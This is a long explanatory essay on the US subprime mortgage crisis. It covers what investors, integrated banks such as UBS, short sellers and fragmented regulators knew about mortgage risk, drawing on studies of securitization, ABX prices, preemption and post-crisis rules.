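Bubb and Kaufman objected in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2014) that lenders had another reason to treat a credit score of 620 as a dividing line. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large government-sponsored mortgage companies, issued guidelines that called for closer checks on borrowers below that score. A lender might follow those guidelines whether or not it planned to sell the loan. Bubb and Kaufman found that defaults jumped at 620 even where the share of loans sold did not. In their view, the jump shows that lenders checked some borrowers less than others, but not that securitization was the reason.

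This is a strong objection to the conclusion about securitization, but it matters less for what a buyer could have found out, because both sides agree that lenders checked less when credit scores were above 620. The investors' data contained credit scores and arrears, so a buyer who compared older loans on either side of 620 could have seen the jump in arrears without knowing its cause.

### Whether prices reflected the defects

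Investors who suspected misreporting should have paid less for the pools that had more of it. Griffin reports that none of the signs of fraud researchers have studied affected the prices of mortgage security tranches, and concludes that the typical buyer didn't know about the problem.

Kruger and Maturana's results cover both ends of the chain. Borrowers whose appraisals looked inflated paid higher interest rates, and their loans were more likely to become delinquent. But inflated appraisals in a pool had essentially no effect on the price of the securities. Someone at the lender had apparently noticed the extra risk, or something that went with it, and charged for it. A rate that was high for the borrower's credit score and down payment was a clue that something else was wrong. Investors could see the rate on each loan but don't seem to have used this clue.

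Foote, Gerardi and Willen argue that investors distrusted all the sellers, which may answer this. Suppose buyers assumed that a tenth of the loans in every pool were misreported, but couldn't tell which pools were worse. They would pay less for every pool, and the worst would still sell for the same price as the best. Similar prices therefore show that buyers did not tell good pools from bad, but not that they trusted the data.

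Buyers may well have had this general suspicion, but it would not have protected them from a seller who knew which pools were worst. It also did not reward honest sellers for accurate records, since a clean pool sold for no more than a bad one.

### Disclosure rules after the crisis

In 2014 the SEC adopted rules that require issuers of mortgage securities to publish standardized data on every loan. The rules apply only to securities that the issuer registers with the SEC for sale to the public. An older rule, 144A, lets issuers sell unregistered securities to institutions that control at least $100 million of securities. Cordell and colleagues note that disclosure in these sales is often less complete. Since the crisis, issuers of mortgage securities without government backing have relied almost entirely on these private sales.

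In September 2025 the SEC published a concept release on how it might revise the disclosure rules and bring mortgage issuers back to the public market. The agency uses concept releases to gather comments before it proposes any change.

Issuers' move to private sales shows that they found registration unattractive, but not which requirement put them off. They may have objected to disclosing detailed loan data, which lenders worry could identify borrowers, or to other duties, such as a certification by the issuer's chief executive. The move also does not show how little their buyers now know, because large institutions can ask for loan data in a private sale.

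The 2014 rules would probably have done little to help buyers in 2006. Investors in mortgage securities already had data on individual loans, and putting that data in a standard format would not have corrected false entries. CDOs were sold privately under Rule 144A, so the rules would not have covered them. The SEC's 2015 due-diligence rules, which also apply to rated private deals, come closer to providing what those buyers lacked.

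## Whether anyone with a wider view acted differently

If divided knowledge hid the risk, a firm that made loans, packaged them and kept some of the securities should have noticed the trouble sooner than a firm that did only one of these jobs. Several large firms did all three. Bear Stearns, the investment bank most closely associated with the subprime market, made loans, securitized them and collected the payments. Its troubles began in June 2007, when two hedge funds it managed reported enormous losses on subprime investments.

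Foote and colleagues reprint a June 2008 Bloomberg ranking of institutions by subprime losses. Six of the top ten, including Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, both securitized subprime loans and owned companies that made them. Bear Stearns is missing only because JPMorgan had taken it over in March.

### Firms that did every job

In the 1990s a home loan could pass through as many as five kinds of firm on its way to an investor. *The Rise and Fall of the Nonconventional Mortgage Industry* (Goldstein and Fligstein 2010) describes how the largest banks later brought these steps in-house. A bank could then collect one fee for selling the loan, another for packaging it and a third for selling the securities. It could also borrow to hold some of the securities and earn the difference in interest.

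This model needed a constant supply of new loans. US mortgage lending fell from almost $4 trillion in 2003 to about $3 trillion in 2004. Prime lending fell from roughly $2.8 trillion to $1 trillion, while all other lending rose from $1.2 trillion to $2 trillion. Goldstein and Fligstein argue that banks moved into riskier loans to keep their securitization operations supplied.

They also found that the largest financial firms greatly increased their holdings of securities backed by riskier loans from 2003 to 2007, and that firms that handled more of the securitization steps themselves were more likely to fail. The peer-reviewed version of their study, *Financial markets as production markets*, links this integration to worse securities and, among large banks worldwide, to bigger investment losses.

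These results contradict the simplest form of the divided-knowledge view, though they don't show what anyone at the integrated firms knew. A firm that built its whole business around risky mortgages also had more money in them, and may have failed for that reason alone.

Integration could also have weakened checks on loans. According to Yue, Fligstein thinks banks had less reason to examine loans from their own subsidiaries than loans from an outside seller. Other researchers had argued that a lender and a securitizer with the same owner would both want good loans. A wider view seems to have helped only when someone had a reason to use it. *Subprime Governance*, a study of integrated mortgage banks, found that integration improved loan performance only at banks with strong corporate governance, mainly because large institutional shareholders monitored them.

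### How UBS lost sight of its own holdings

The Swiss bank UBS built CDOs and invested in them. It wrote down about $42.8 billion from the start of 2007 to mid-2008, far more than most of its competitors. UBS explained its 2007 losses to shareholders in April 2008, and its regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, published a second account, *Subprime Crisis* (2008), that autumn. Three parts of the bank had bought mortgage-related securities for different purposes.

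| Part of UBS | What it held | Purpose | Write-downs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDO desk | About $50 billion of super-senior tranches | Earning a thin margin on slices that outside investors found unattractive | About $21.7 billion |
| Foreign exchange and cash desk | About $30 billion of securities backed by mortgages, car loans, student loans and other debts | Investing the bank's spare cash | $1.99 billion on the bank's liquidity reserves |
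| Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house investment manager | Similar assets, including some riskier than super-senior tranches | Letting wealthy clients invest alongside the bank | About $9.4 billion |

The shareholder report said UBS had bought $20.8 billion of its super-senior tranches from third parties, so the CDO desk was not just holding products it had failed to sell. In *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*, Salmon dropped his earlier guess that banks were stuck with tranches nobody wanted after reading this in the report.

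Senior managers never received a clear total for the whole bank, because their reports showed only net positions, which left out any tranche a desk had hedged. But for the largest group of super-senior tranches, the hedge usually covered only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses. The desk based that level on past price movements and treated the position as fully hedged.

If the desk held a $100 million tranche with protection against the first 3 percent of losses, the reports would show zero exposure. UBS's super-senior write-downs were about 43 percent of the $50 billion it held. The same percentage loss on this tranche would cost the bank $40 million after the hedge paid out.

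UBS's main risk measure, value at risk (VaR), also failed to capture this risk. VaR estimates, usually from past prices, how much a portfolio could lose over a short period in all but the worst cases. The prices of AAA securities had hardly moved, so the super-senior tranches added almost nothing to the bank's VaR. Most desks had no limit on the face value of what they could hold. Risk managers approved each large CDO deal separately, sometimes after the desk already owned the tranche. In August 2007 UBS had 173.8 billion Swiss francs of positions that would lose money if the US mortgage market fell and 66.1 billion of positions that would gain.

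UBS's own mortgage analysts had some of the missing knowledge. They gave a 2005 presentation subtitled "Its (Almost) All About Home Prices", and their reports showed that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out BBB tranches. The research group later held a telephone presentation for investors called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" UBS's clients could therefore hear a warning that its own CDO desk did not act on. But even the analysts did not expect the AAA securities to suffer, so someone still had to work out how the failure of the BBB tranches would affect a CDO.

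While reviewing the losses at Dillon Read, the bank's internal auditors told a risk committee that losses could quickly use up the protection below a super-senior tranche. The committee asked for a detailed study of the investment bank's own holdings, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

This is good evidence that knowledge can be divided inside a single firm. But UBS also made the mistake about house prices. Its staff considered harsher assumptions for their stress tests, which estimate losses in a bad year, and rejected them as unrealistic. A full list of the holdings would not have corrected that judgment, although seeing a total of $50 billion might have led managers to set a limit.

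The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that UBS managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks just for a bigger bonus, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. Its investigators relied partly on the bank's own inquiry and on interviews with people who had reason to defend themselves. The commission admitted that it had missed the danger too, so it was not a disinterested judge. It still ruled that UBS had violated the legal requirement of proper business conduct.

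### Firms that compared notes

The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) looks for differences between large banks and securities firms that had coped well and those that had not. Bank supervisors from five countries sent a questionnaire to eleven firms and met their senior managers in November 2007.

At some of the more successful firms, managers raised their concerns with senior executives as early as the summer of 2006, which gave the firm up to a year to sell or hedge while doing so was still cheap. Some firms used information from their consumer lending businesses about rising defaults to decide how many assets to hold for future CDOs. They did not trust the agencies' ratings of complex securities and had developed their own expertise to assess the underlying assets. Once the turmoil began, they were also more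 likely to sell a small part of a holding to find out what it was worth.

In the firms that struggled, departments often kept information to themselves. In some, one group of managers could see that lending standards were slipping while another kept buying loans and securities of declining quality. The struggling firms tended to keep valuing super-senior tranches at or near their full price even after the underlying mortgages had visibly deteriorated. Some assumed that the tranches would be as stable as AAA corporate debt.

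These findings fit the divided-knowledge view much better than the record of the integrated firms does, because what mattered was whether people inside a firm talked to each other. But the supervisors also found firms that had recognized the extra risk and accepted it, so sharing more information would not have helped them.

Eleven firms are too few to separate the effect of good communication from that of luck, caution or a smaller mortgage business. Both the supervisors and the managers they questioned also already knew which firms had lost money, and people at a firm that has avoided a disaster will naturally remember its meetings as frank and useful. The supervisors called their findings interim. The Senior Supervisors Group's follow-up, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (October 2009), says the first report compared how firms withstood the fall of 2007,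 so a firm that did well in that comparison could still have got into trouble in 2008.

The supervisors did not name the firms in their comparison, but Goldman Sachs is the best-known example of a bank that changed course. In December 2006, after its mortgage business had lost money for several days in a row, its finance chief, David Viniar, met with traders and risk managers, and the firm began to reduce its exposure. In 2007 it went further and bet that mortgage securities would fall in value. A Senate investigation later criticized Goldman for continuing to sell these securities to clients while making that bet. Goldman denied that it had made a massive bet against them.

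Goldman's reversal began with losses its accountants recorded every day at market prices, not with a discovery about the loans. A bank that kept its holdings at full value would not have seen those losses. Goldman was also a securitizer with access to due-diligence reports, so its example can't show whether an investor with only public information would have reacted in time.

### What the short sellers knew

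Some investors without access to those reports made fortunes from the crash by buying credit default swaps on mortgage securities. John Paulson, who had bet against the Abacus deal, earned $15 billion, according to a book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman that Foote and colleagues cite. Neither Paulson nor his colleague Paolo Pellegrini had traded mortgages before. One potential investor hesitated because the leading mortgage specialists were far more optimistic than Paulson.

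Paulson and Pellegrini based their bet on a chart of house prices. After inflation, prices had risen 1.4 percent a year from 1975 to 2000 and more than 7 percent a year over the next five years. They concluded that prices would have to fall almost 40 percent to return to their old trend. The two growth rates alone imply a smaller fall of about 24 percent, because five years at 7 percent raise prices by 40 percent, while five years at 1.4 percent raise them by 7 percent. Even that was much larger than the 14 percent fall in the worst of Lehman's five forecasts.

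Michael Burry, who ran the hedge fund Scion Capital, looked at the loans instead. He read dozens of prospectuses and skimmed hundreds more to find the worst pools, then bought protection against default on the securities those loans backed. All the information he used was public. His fund made almost $1 billion. The writer Michael Lewis suggests that Burry may have been the only investor to do such old-fashioned credit analysis, which is probably an exaggeration, since specialists had studied loan records before CDO managers outbid them.

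Magnetar, a hedge fund near Chicago, bought the riskiest slices of CDOs, which banks found hard to sell, and bought protection on safer slices. Suppose a fund pays $10 million for a bottom slice that yields 20 percent a year, and spends $1.5 million a year to insure $100 million of higher slices. If the housing market holds up, the fund earns $500,000 a year. If all the BBB tranches fail together, it loses the $10 million and collects as much as $100 million. A trade like this profits from high default correlation, which the rating agencies had underestimated.

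Magnetar may also have had information that other investors lacked. In 2011 the SEC alleged that the fund had played a significant role in choosing the assets of a CDO called Squared, and that JPMorgan had not told investors this. JPMorgan paid $153.6 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the charges, and the SEC did not charge Magnetar. As with Paulson and Abacus, the private information was about how the deal was built, not about the borrowers.

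A short seller did not have to be certain that house prices would fall. In mid-2006, protection on $100 million of BBB tranches cost about $1.33 million a year, or $4 million over three years. Lehman's analysts had assumed a 5 percent chance of a nationwide fall. At that probability, and assuming a fall would wipe out the tranches, the expected payout was $5 million. The bet was roughly fair even for someone who accepted Lehman's probabilities, and very attractive to anyone who thought a crash was more likely.

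Public information was enough to justify serious doubt about BBB tranches, but that doesn't mean most investors should have been confident of a crash. Anyone who made Paulson's bet in 2003 would have paid premiums for years while house prices rose, and books are rarely written about investors who bet too early. Many pension funds and insurers could not easily have made the same bet, but they could have declined to buy the securities.

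The short sellers' success is also compatible with concealment, since investors who had seen the due-diligence reports would have had even more reason to bet against the loans. But their success weakens the claim that only someone who had worked inside several parts of the chain could have seen the danger. Burry had a lot to gain and no deadline, and he acted as the cost argument would predict. Paulson hardly needed the loan data, which supports the view that people's main mistake was about house prices.

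### What the ABX price revealed

Traders who disagreed about subprime mortgages could bet against each other through the ABX. Each index averaged the prices of credit default swaps on twenty subprime MBS tranches that had the same original rating and came from the same six-month period. Saleuddin (2016), in *Should credit risks be marked to market in crisis?*, gives the theoretical price as

price = 100 + value of future premiums − value of expected losses.

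If the premiums are worth $4 and traders expect losses of $6, the price is $98. A buyer of protection pays the $2 difference from $100 upfront, then the regular premium. A trader who expects losses of $10 thinks the index is worth $94, so buying protection at $98 looks cheap. A trader who expects losses of $3 would sell protection. As they trade, the price moves toward a level where demand for protection matches supply.

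Traders did not have to explain their pessimism, so an analysis of California loans and a chart of national house prices could both affect the same price. But traders with more money affected it more, whether or not they knew more. Synthetic CDOs sold large amounts of protection on similar tranches, and many of their investors relied on ratings. Those investors' demand may have kept prices high while informed investors grew worried.

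For most of 2006 the ABX indexes stayed close to 100. The BBB- index for the newest securities began trading in the high nineties in January 2007 and had lost about a third of its value by the end of February, while the AAA indexes hardly moved until July. By early spring, anyone could see that traders expected heavy losses on the kind of tranche that filled mezzanine CDOs. UBS's research group considered the choice between models and ABX prices extremely important at the time, but the CDO desk kept adding super-senior tranches through the second quarter.

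The index price did not show how correlated defaults would be. Ignoring premiums, a price of 85 could mean that 15 of every 100 tranches were certain to fail, or that there was a 15 percent chance they would all fail. The second case is far more dangerous for a CDO's AAA holders. A trader could therefore agree with the market about BBB tranches and still think a CDO's AAA tranches were safe.

Economists later argued over whether ABX prices, mainly those of the AAA indexes in 2008 and 2009, had reflected likely losses or only panic. In June 2009, buyers paid about $67 up front to insure $100 of one AAA index. Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace calculated that no default rate could justify this price if lenders recovered more than 34 percent of what defaulting borrowers owed. They doubted that banks should use the index to value their mortgage securities.

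Saleuddin objects that their simple model covers only one period and assumes that 25 percent of borrowers repay early, when the actual figure had averaged about 4 percent over the previous year. Using a three-year version with early repayment of 10 percent a year, he finds that AAA holders begin to lose money if 20 percent of loans default each year and lenders recover 20 percent. If 30 percent default each year, AAA holders lose everything.

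This shows that large AAA losses were possible, but it doesn't fully justify the price. Saleuddin reports that defaults were running at about 20 percent a year in mid-2008 and that lenders were recovering about 30 percent in June 2009. At that default rate, his model produces a loss of only about 6 percent on the AAA tranche, even if lenders recover just 20 percent. He points out that the model's three-year period is still too short, so a longer one might give larger losses.

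He also found that two public figures explained 89 percent of the differences in price. For a pool with 20 percent of its balance more than 60 days late and total losses of 5 percent so far, his formula gives a price of about

99.4 − 0.736 × 20 − 1.976 × 5 = 75.

The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because late payments and losses kept rising during the crisis while prices fell. Two measures that each move mostly in one direction will fit closely even if neither causes the other.

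There is much less doubt about the BBB indexes. Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote in 2007 that BBB tranches from 2006 and 2007 would probably lose nearly all their value on average. By the end of 2014, the tranches in the two 2007 BBB indexes had lost everything, and those in the two 2006 indexes had lost about 95 percent. The indexes were still priced much too high after the early 2007 drop, which may have looked like panic.

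### Insiders' losses and insiders' pay

Foote and colleagues say the losses at Merrill Lynch, Citigroup and similar firms are perhaps the best evidence against the idea that insiders cheated outsiders. If bankers had known the securities would fail, their firms should have sold them all. Executives at Bear Stearns had put their own money into the two hedge funds that collapsed.

The usual reply is that employees do not bear their bank's losses. UBS acknowledged, in a report quoted by Swissinfo, that it based bonuses on gross revenue, "with no formal account taken of the quality or sustainability of those earnings". If a desk earned an annual margin of 0.10 percent on $50 billion of super-senior tranches and its staff received a tenth of the income, the bank would earn $50 million a year and the staff $5 million. A write-down of $21.7 billion would equal more than 400 years of that income,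 but the staff would keep the bonuses they had already received.

The executives' pay also weakens the Bear Stearns example. Lucian Bebchuk and two colleagues calculated in 2010 that the bank's top five executives took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales from 2000 to 2008. They lost a great deal when the shares collapsed, but they had already cashed out much of their earlier gains.

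Even with such pay, it is hard to explain why UBS bought super-senior tranches from other banks if its staff expected them to fail. A bank might keep its own tranche to get a profitable deal done, but it had no such reason to buy a rival's. The losses are therefore strong evidence that few people at these banks expected the top tranches to collapse, but weak evidence about what they knew of the loans.

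### What risk-retention rules assume

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, part of Congress's response to the crisis, generally requires securitizers to keep at least 5 percent of the credit risk in a deal, but exempts home loans that meet certain standards. The rule is meant to make securitizers check loans more carefully by putting their own money at stake.

A securitizer's incentive to look for bad loans depends on which 5 percent of a deal it keeps. If a $100 million pool loses $4 million, a firm that holds 5 percent of every tranche loses $200,000, while one that holds the bottom $5 million loses the full $4 million. UBS kept much more than 5 percent of many deals, but it kept the top tranche, which seemed to need the least checking.

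Craig Furfine, a finance professor at Northwestern University, studied loans on commercial property before and after the retention rule took effect. He found that borrowers in the later deals owed less relative to the value of the property and had more income to cover their payments, but paid higher interest rates. This suggests that retention can make lending more cautious, though he did not study home loans or a boom like that of 2006.

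Foote and colleagues doubt that a 5 percent retention rule would have prevented the crisis. A firm that expects rising house prices to cover any losses will gladly keep that share, or much more. Retention works best against a seller who knows the loans are bad, but it does little when the seller and buyer make the same mistake.

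## What US regulators could see and what they could do

A buyer and a seller who both expect house prices to rise are unlikely to correct each other. A regulator might have corrected them, since it had no securities to sell and could demand information that a firm's competitors could not. But at least eight kinds of regulator had some authority over the mortgage chain, and each saw a different part of it.

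A bank's supervisor depended on its charter, the license it operated under. As Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) explain in *Inconsistent Regulators*, national banks answered to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). State banks answered to their state and also to either the Federal Reserve, if they had joined its system, or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), if they hadn't. Federal savings banks, known as thrifts, answered to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). A lender that took no deposits, such as New Century, had no bank supervisor.

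| Regulator | Link it supervised | Information it collected | What it could forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agencies | State banks, independent lenders and brokers | Bank examinations and license records | Loan terms banned by state law, except at exempt lenders |
| Federal Reserve | State banks in its system, and companies that owned banks | Quarterly accounts and examinations | Unsafe banking, and unfair or deceptive mortgage practices at any lender |
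| OCC | National banks and their subsidiaries | Quarterly accounts and examinations | Unsafe banking |
| OTS | Thrifts and the companies that owned them, including the insurer AIG | Accounts and examinations | Unsafe practices |
| FDIC | State banks outside the Federal Reserve System; deposit insurance for the rest | Quarterly accounts and examinations | Unsafe banking, by withdrawing insurance if necessary |
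| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Independent lenders and brokers | Complaints and its own investigations; no regular examinations | Deceptive practices, mostly case by case |
| SEC | Public securities offerings and the big investment banks | Prospectuses and company reports | Misleading disclosure, and risky practices at the investment banks |
| Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Their accounts and examinations | Unsafe practices at those two companies |
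| No agency | Most swaps between financial firms, after a law passed in 2000 | No central record | Little apart from fraud |

These agencies may have failed to stop the build-up because none of them could see enough of it, or because they saw enough and chose not to act. Better data would help only in the first case.

### What regulators could not see

Independent mortgage lenders were the most obvious gap in oversight at the start of the chain. States licensed them and the FTC could sue them, but no federal agency regularly examined their loans.

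Even so, regulators had more information about these loans than they used. Federal law required most lenders to report each loan's size and location, along with the borrower's income. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) linked these reports to the monthly payment records for securitized loans. The two sets of records had no common identifier, so the study matched them by each loan's date, amount, purpose and neighborhood. It matched about 2.5 million of more than 3.5 million loans. The linked records showed who had regulated the lender and whether the borrower was paying.

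A regulator could have tried the same thing before the crisis. Lenders filed their reports only once a year, so the results would have been somewhat out of date, but they could still have shown which lenders' borrowers were falling behind on their payments.

This would not have shown who would bear the losses. A 2000 law barred federal and state regulation of swaps traded privately between firms, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission calls it a key turning point on the way to the crisis. A month before Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's derivatives had created.

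AIG had a huge and complicated business selling credit default swaps on super-senior tranches through a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products. The OTS, which mainly oversaw home lenders, supervised the parent company because AIG also owned a savings bank. The OTS could question AIG about its own contracts, but had no central record of what other firms had sold on the same loans.

The OTS was poorly placed to understand the danger, but it had access to AIG and did not need information about the whole market to ask how the company would pay if the tranches lost value. According to the commission, AIG's senior managers did not know the terms and risks of these swaps, and no rule required the company to set aside capital for them.

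The Federal Reserve had a much broader view of the economy. *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the 2008 Financial Crisis* (Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz, 2014) examines transcripts from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates. It finds that members showed surprisingly little awareness of a serious financial crisis as late as December 2007.

In Fligstein's account, the committee could not connect the housing market, subprime lending and the securities built from the loans because its members understood the economy mainly through macroeconomics, which deals with totals such as output, employment and prices. With that framework, they could follow each development without seeing how all three formed a single crisis.

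A VoxEU article similarly finds that very few of the 1,000 to 1,500 documents the Federal Reserve published each year discussed risks to the financial system as a whole. Some pointed to growing problems, including a 2005 speech by Fed chairman Alan Greenspan, but those concerns did not last.

This is good evidence that people in one institution can have much of the relevant information and still fail to connect it. It is weaker evidence about what the Federal Reserve's bank examiners knew, because the committee met to set interest rates rather than to review loan files. It also does not explain the weak lending rules, because regulators did not have to foresee how a CDO would fail in order to ban loans to people who could not repay.

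### The lending rules that came too late

In 1994 Congress passed the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act (HOEPA), which restricted the terms of very expensive home loans. Lenders could easily stay below its price limits, and Ding and colleagues note that hardly any mortgages made during the years they studied were expensive enough to qualify.

For a first mortgage, the interest-rate test was generally 8 percentage points above the yield on comparable government bonds, or roughly 13 percent in mid-2006. The 2/28 loan described at the start of the chain began at 8.31 percent and would have stayed below 12 percent even after the payment increases in that example.

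But HOEPA also gave the Federal Reserve a much wider power to ban mortgage practices it found unfair or deceptive. This power covered loans at any price and from any lender, including independent lenders that the Federal Reserve did not supervise.

The Federal Reserve made little use of this power until July 2008. It then adopted a rule requiring lenders to verify income on higher-priced mortgages and to consider whether the borrower could repay without relying on the value of the house. Most of the rule took effect in October 2009, long after the subprime market had collapsed. The Federal Reserve wrote the rule under existing law, so a lack of legal authority cannot explain the delay.

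An earlier rule would have covered many of the loans discussed here, since about two in five subprime borrowers in 2006 had not fully documented their income. It would not have caught everything, because misreporting was about as common on fully documented loans, as Griffin and Maturana found, and a borrower with a real income could still owe more than the house was worth after prices fell.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concludes that regulators had "ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". Its main example is the Federal Reserve's failure to set prudent lending standards, which the Commission says no other body had the power to set. It also says the SEC could have made the big investment banks hold more capital, and that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and other regulators could have restrained Citigroup.

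The same report gives evidence that officials did not understand what they were regulating. They thought the chain had spread risk widely, when in fact it had concentrated risk. Some officials debated whether there was a housing bubble, but senior officials did not recognize that its collapse could threaten the whole financial system. In the summer of 2007 they described the two failed Bear Stearns funds as "relatively unique", although many other funds faced the same risks.

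These findings are compatible, because an official who thinks banks can look after themselves has little reason to impose rules on them or to collect data that might show they can't. It is therefore fair to say that regulators "chose not to", but this doesn't establish that they expected disaster and let it happen.

Four of the commission's ten members dissented. Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas argued that the majority had put too much weight on US regulation. They noted that European countries with different rules also had housing bubbles and failing banks, so they looked for causes shared by the US and Europe, such as a worldwide credit boom. Peter Wallison wrote a separate dissent blaming US housing policy, which he said had created a vast number of risky mortgages by pushing lenders to serve borrowers with weaker credit.

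The majority rejected Wallison's explanation. It found that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had followed other lenders into risky mortgages rather than led them, and that official affordable-housing targets had contributed only marginally. The loans the two companies bought or guaranteed had much lower delinquency rates than loans securitized by other firms.

The comparison with Europe is a stronger objection because it suggests that better US lending rules might not have prevented a financial crisis. But it doesn't undermine the narrower finding that the Federal Reserve could have stopped many of the worst US loans and did not.

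### Choosing a supervisor

A bank that disliked its supervisor could switch to another by changing its charter. The OCC and OTS both relied on fees from the firms they supervised, so each lost income when a large bank left.

Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, became a thrift in 2007. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, say it moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency was examining its property appraisals more closely. The Federal Reserve had also criticized option ARMs, mortgages that let borrowers pay so little that their debt grew.

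Countrywide changed its charter to avoid supervisors who had begun to notice a problem. But it moved after making most of its boom-time loans, so the change can't have caused them. The move is better evidence of the pressure on regulators, who knew that being strict could lose them their largest clients.

Divided oversight also caused delay when a bank did not switch regulators. The OTS was the main supervisor of Washington Mutual, a $300 billion thrift, and the FDIC insured its deposits. A congressional investigation blamed the bank's failure largely on inconsistent oversight by the two agencies, which delayed corrective action.

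Federal regulators could also exempt their banks from state laws. Engel and McCoy (2012) recount in *Federal Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection* that Congress took no action against predatory lending during the subprime boom, so states and cities passed their own laws. Lenders fought these laws, most effectively by arguing that federal rules overrode them under the legal principle of preemption.

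The OTS exempted federal thrifts from state lending laws in 1996. In August 2003 the OCC ruled that Georgia's lending law did not apply to National City Bank or its subprime subsidiary, First Franklin. In February 2004 the OCC exempted all national banks and their operating subsidiaries from most state mortgage laws.

An independent lender in Georgia still had to obey state law, but a bank could buy that lender and make it exempt. According to Ding and colleagues, exempt lenders' share of high-cost loans in states with anti-predatory lending laws rose from 16 percent in 2004 to 46 percent in 2007. Some banks, including JPMorgan Chase and HSBC, switched to national charters after the OCC's decision.

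### Measuring the effect of preemption

Ding and colleagues tested whether the exemption led to more defaults. They studied about 1.1 million securitized loans made from 2002 through 2006 and counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. They adjusted for differences in credit scores, debt, local house prices and unemployment.

National banks became exempt in 2004, while independent mortgage companies remained subject to state law. If the exemption mattered, national banks' loans should have worsened more than the independents' loans in states with strong laws. For each group of lenders in those states, Ding and colleagues calculated an odds ratio, which compares its odds of default with those of national banks in states without strong laws. They then calculated

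preemption effect = (banks' ratio after ÷ before) ÷ (independents' ratio after ÷ before).

For fixed-rate refinance loans, the banks' ratio rose about 32 percent, from 0.653 to about 0.86, while the independents' ratio rose about 10 percent. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 gives 1.20, so preemption appears to have raised the odds of default by 20 percent.

About 12 percent of fixed-rate refinance loans in the sample defaulted. Raising the odds of default by 20 percent would bring that to about 14 percent, a real increase but much too small to explain the crisis.

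For adjustable-rate refinance loans, which defaulted more than twice as often, the effect of preemption was close to zero. It was 1.2 percent for loans made in 2004 and slightly negative for those made in 2005 and 2006. Preemption did not clearly harm home-purchase loans either, perhaps because many state laws covered mainly refinancing.

The exemption also seems to have changed the kinds of loans the banks made. Before 2004, national banks' odds of making a fixed-rate refinance loan with risky features were 67 percent lower in states with strong laws than elsewhere, but in 2005 and 2006 they were only 50 percent lower. The independents' odds rose too, but by less.

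These results assume that the two kinds of lender would have changed in the same way without preemption, which nobody can check. The sample also leaves out loans that ended in repayment or foreclosure before December 2006. The results changed between versions of the study. In *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis*, Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2012) describe their findings as most robust for adjustable-rate refinance loans, the type for which the earlier report had found almost no effect. Both versions support the view that preemption increased risk, but the size of the effect for any one type of loan is uncertain.

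Preemption may have done more damage by increasing the amount of lending. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2016) estimates that it raised annual lending by 11 percent from 2004 through 2006, and associates this with a 3.3 percent rise in the annual growth rate of house prices. Delinquencies fell during the boom and rose during the bust.

Here a legal change increased credit and house prices then rose, although Foote and colleagues doubt that easier credit caused the house price boom. A regulator could have misread the results of its own decision, because the additional lending made borrowers look safer for the first few years.

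### Two examiners at the same bank

If lack of information were the main problem, two regulators who examined the same bank under the same rules should have reached similar conclusions. Agarwal and colleagues tested this using a system, introduced by Congress to reduce paperwork, in which state and federal examiners took turns examining many state banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The banks could not choose who came next, so any consistent difference in the results should reflect the examiners rather than the banks.

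Examiners grade a bank's capital, loans, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, then give it an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Agarwal and colleagues found that from 1996 through 2010, federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and state examiners 38 percent. Federal examiners made 69 percent of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades.

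The largest difference was in the grade for management, which leaves the most room for judgment. Banks also reported slightly more bad loans and slightly more capital during periods of federal supervision. Their lending did not grow more slowly, so stricter examination did not seem to reduce the supply of credit.

In states where the gap between state and federal ratings was wider, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government aid they received during the crisis. This could partly reflect weaker local economies. But Agarwal and colleagues also found that a wide gap at a particular bank predicted later trouble there.

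State examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high, which suggests that they worried about the effect on the local economy. They were also more lenient where their agencies had less money and fewer skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

The study is strong evidence that an agency's priorities affect how it responds to what it sees. It does not show that regulators' willingness to act mattered more than their knowledge, because an understaffed agency may also miss problems. The banks in the study were also very different from the firms at the center of the mortgage chain. They were generally small, and the main comparison left out national banks and thrifts.

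The two sets of research are compatible because they measure different things. States were stricter about predatory loan terms, while federal examiners were stricter about whether small banks were sound. Making one level of government responsible for both could therefore have strengthened one kind of protection and weakened the other.

### What Congress built afterward

Congress tried to fix both problems with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act abolished the OTS, created three new bodies, required firms to report swaps to regulators, and made it harder for federal agencies to override state consumer laws.

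The Financial Stability Oversight Council brings the main regulators together under the Treasury secretary to look for risks that no single agency would notice. Its strongest power over individual firms, which it has largely left unused, is to place a large financial firm that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision. That would have been one way to deal with AIG before the crisis. The council later did this to four firms, including AIG, but none remained under that supervision by October 2018. In December 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the council should pay more attention to economic growth and the burden of regulation.

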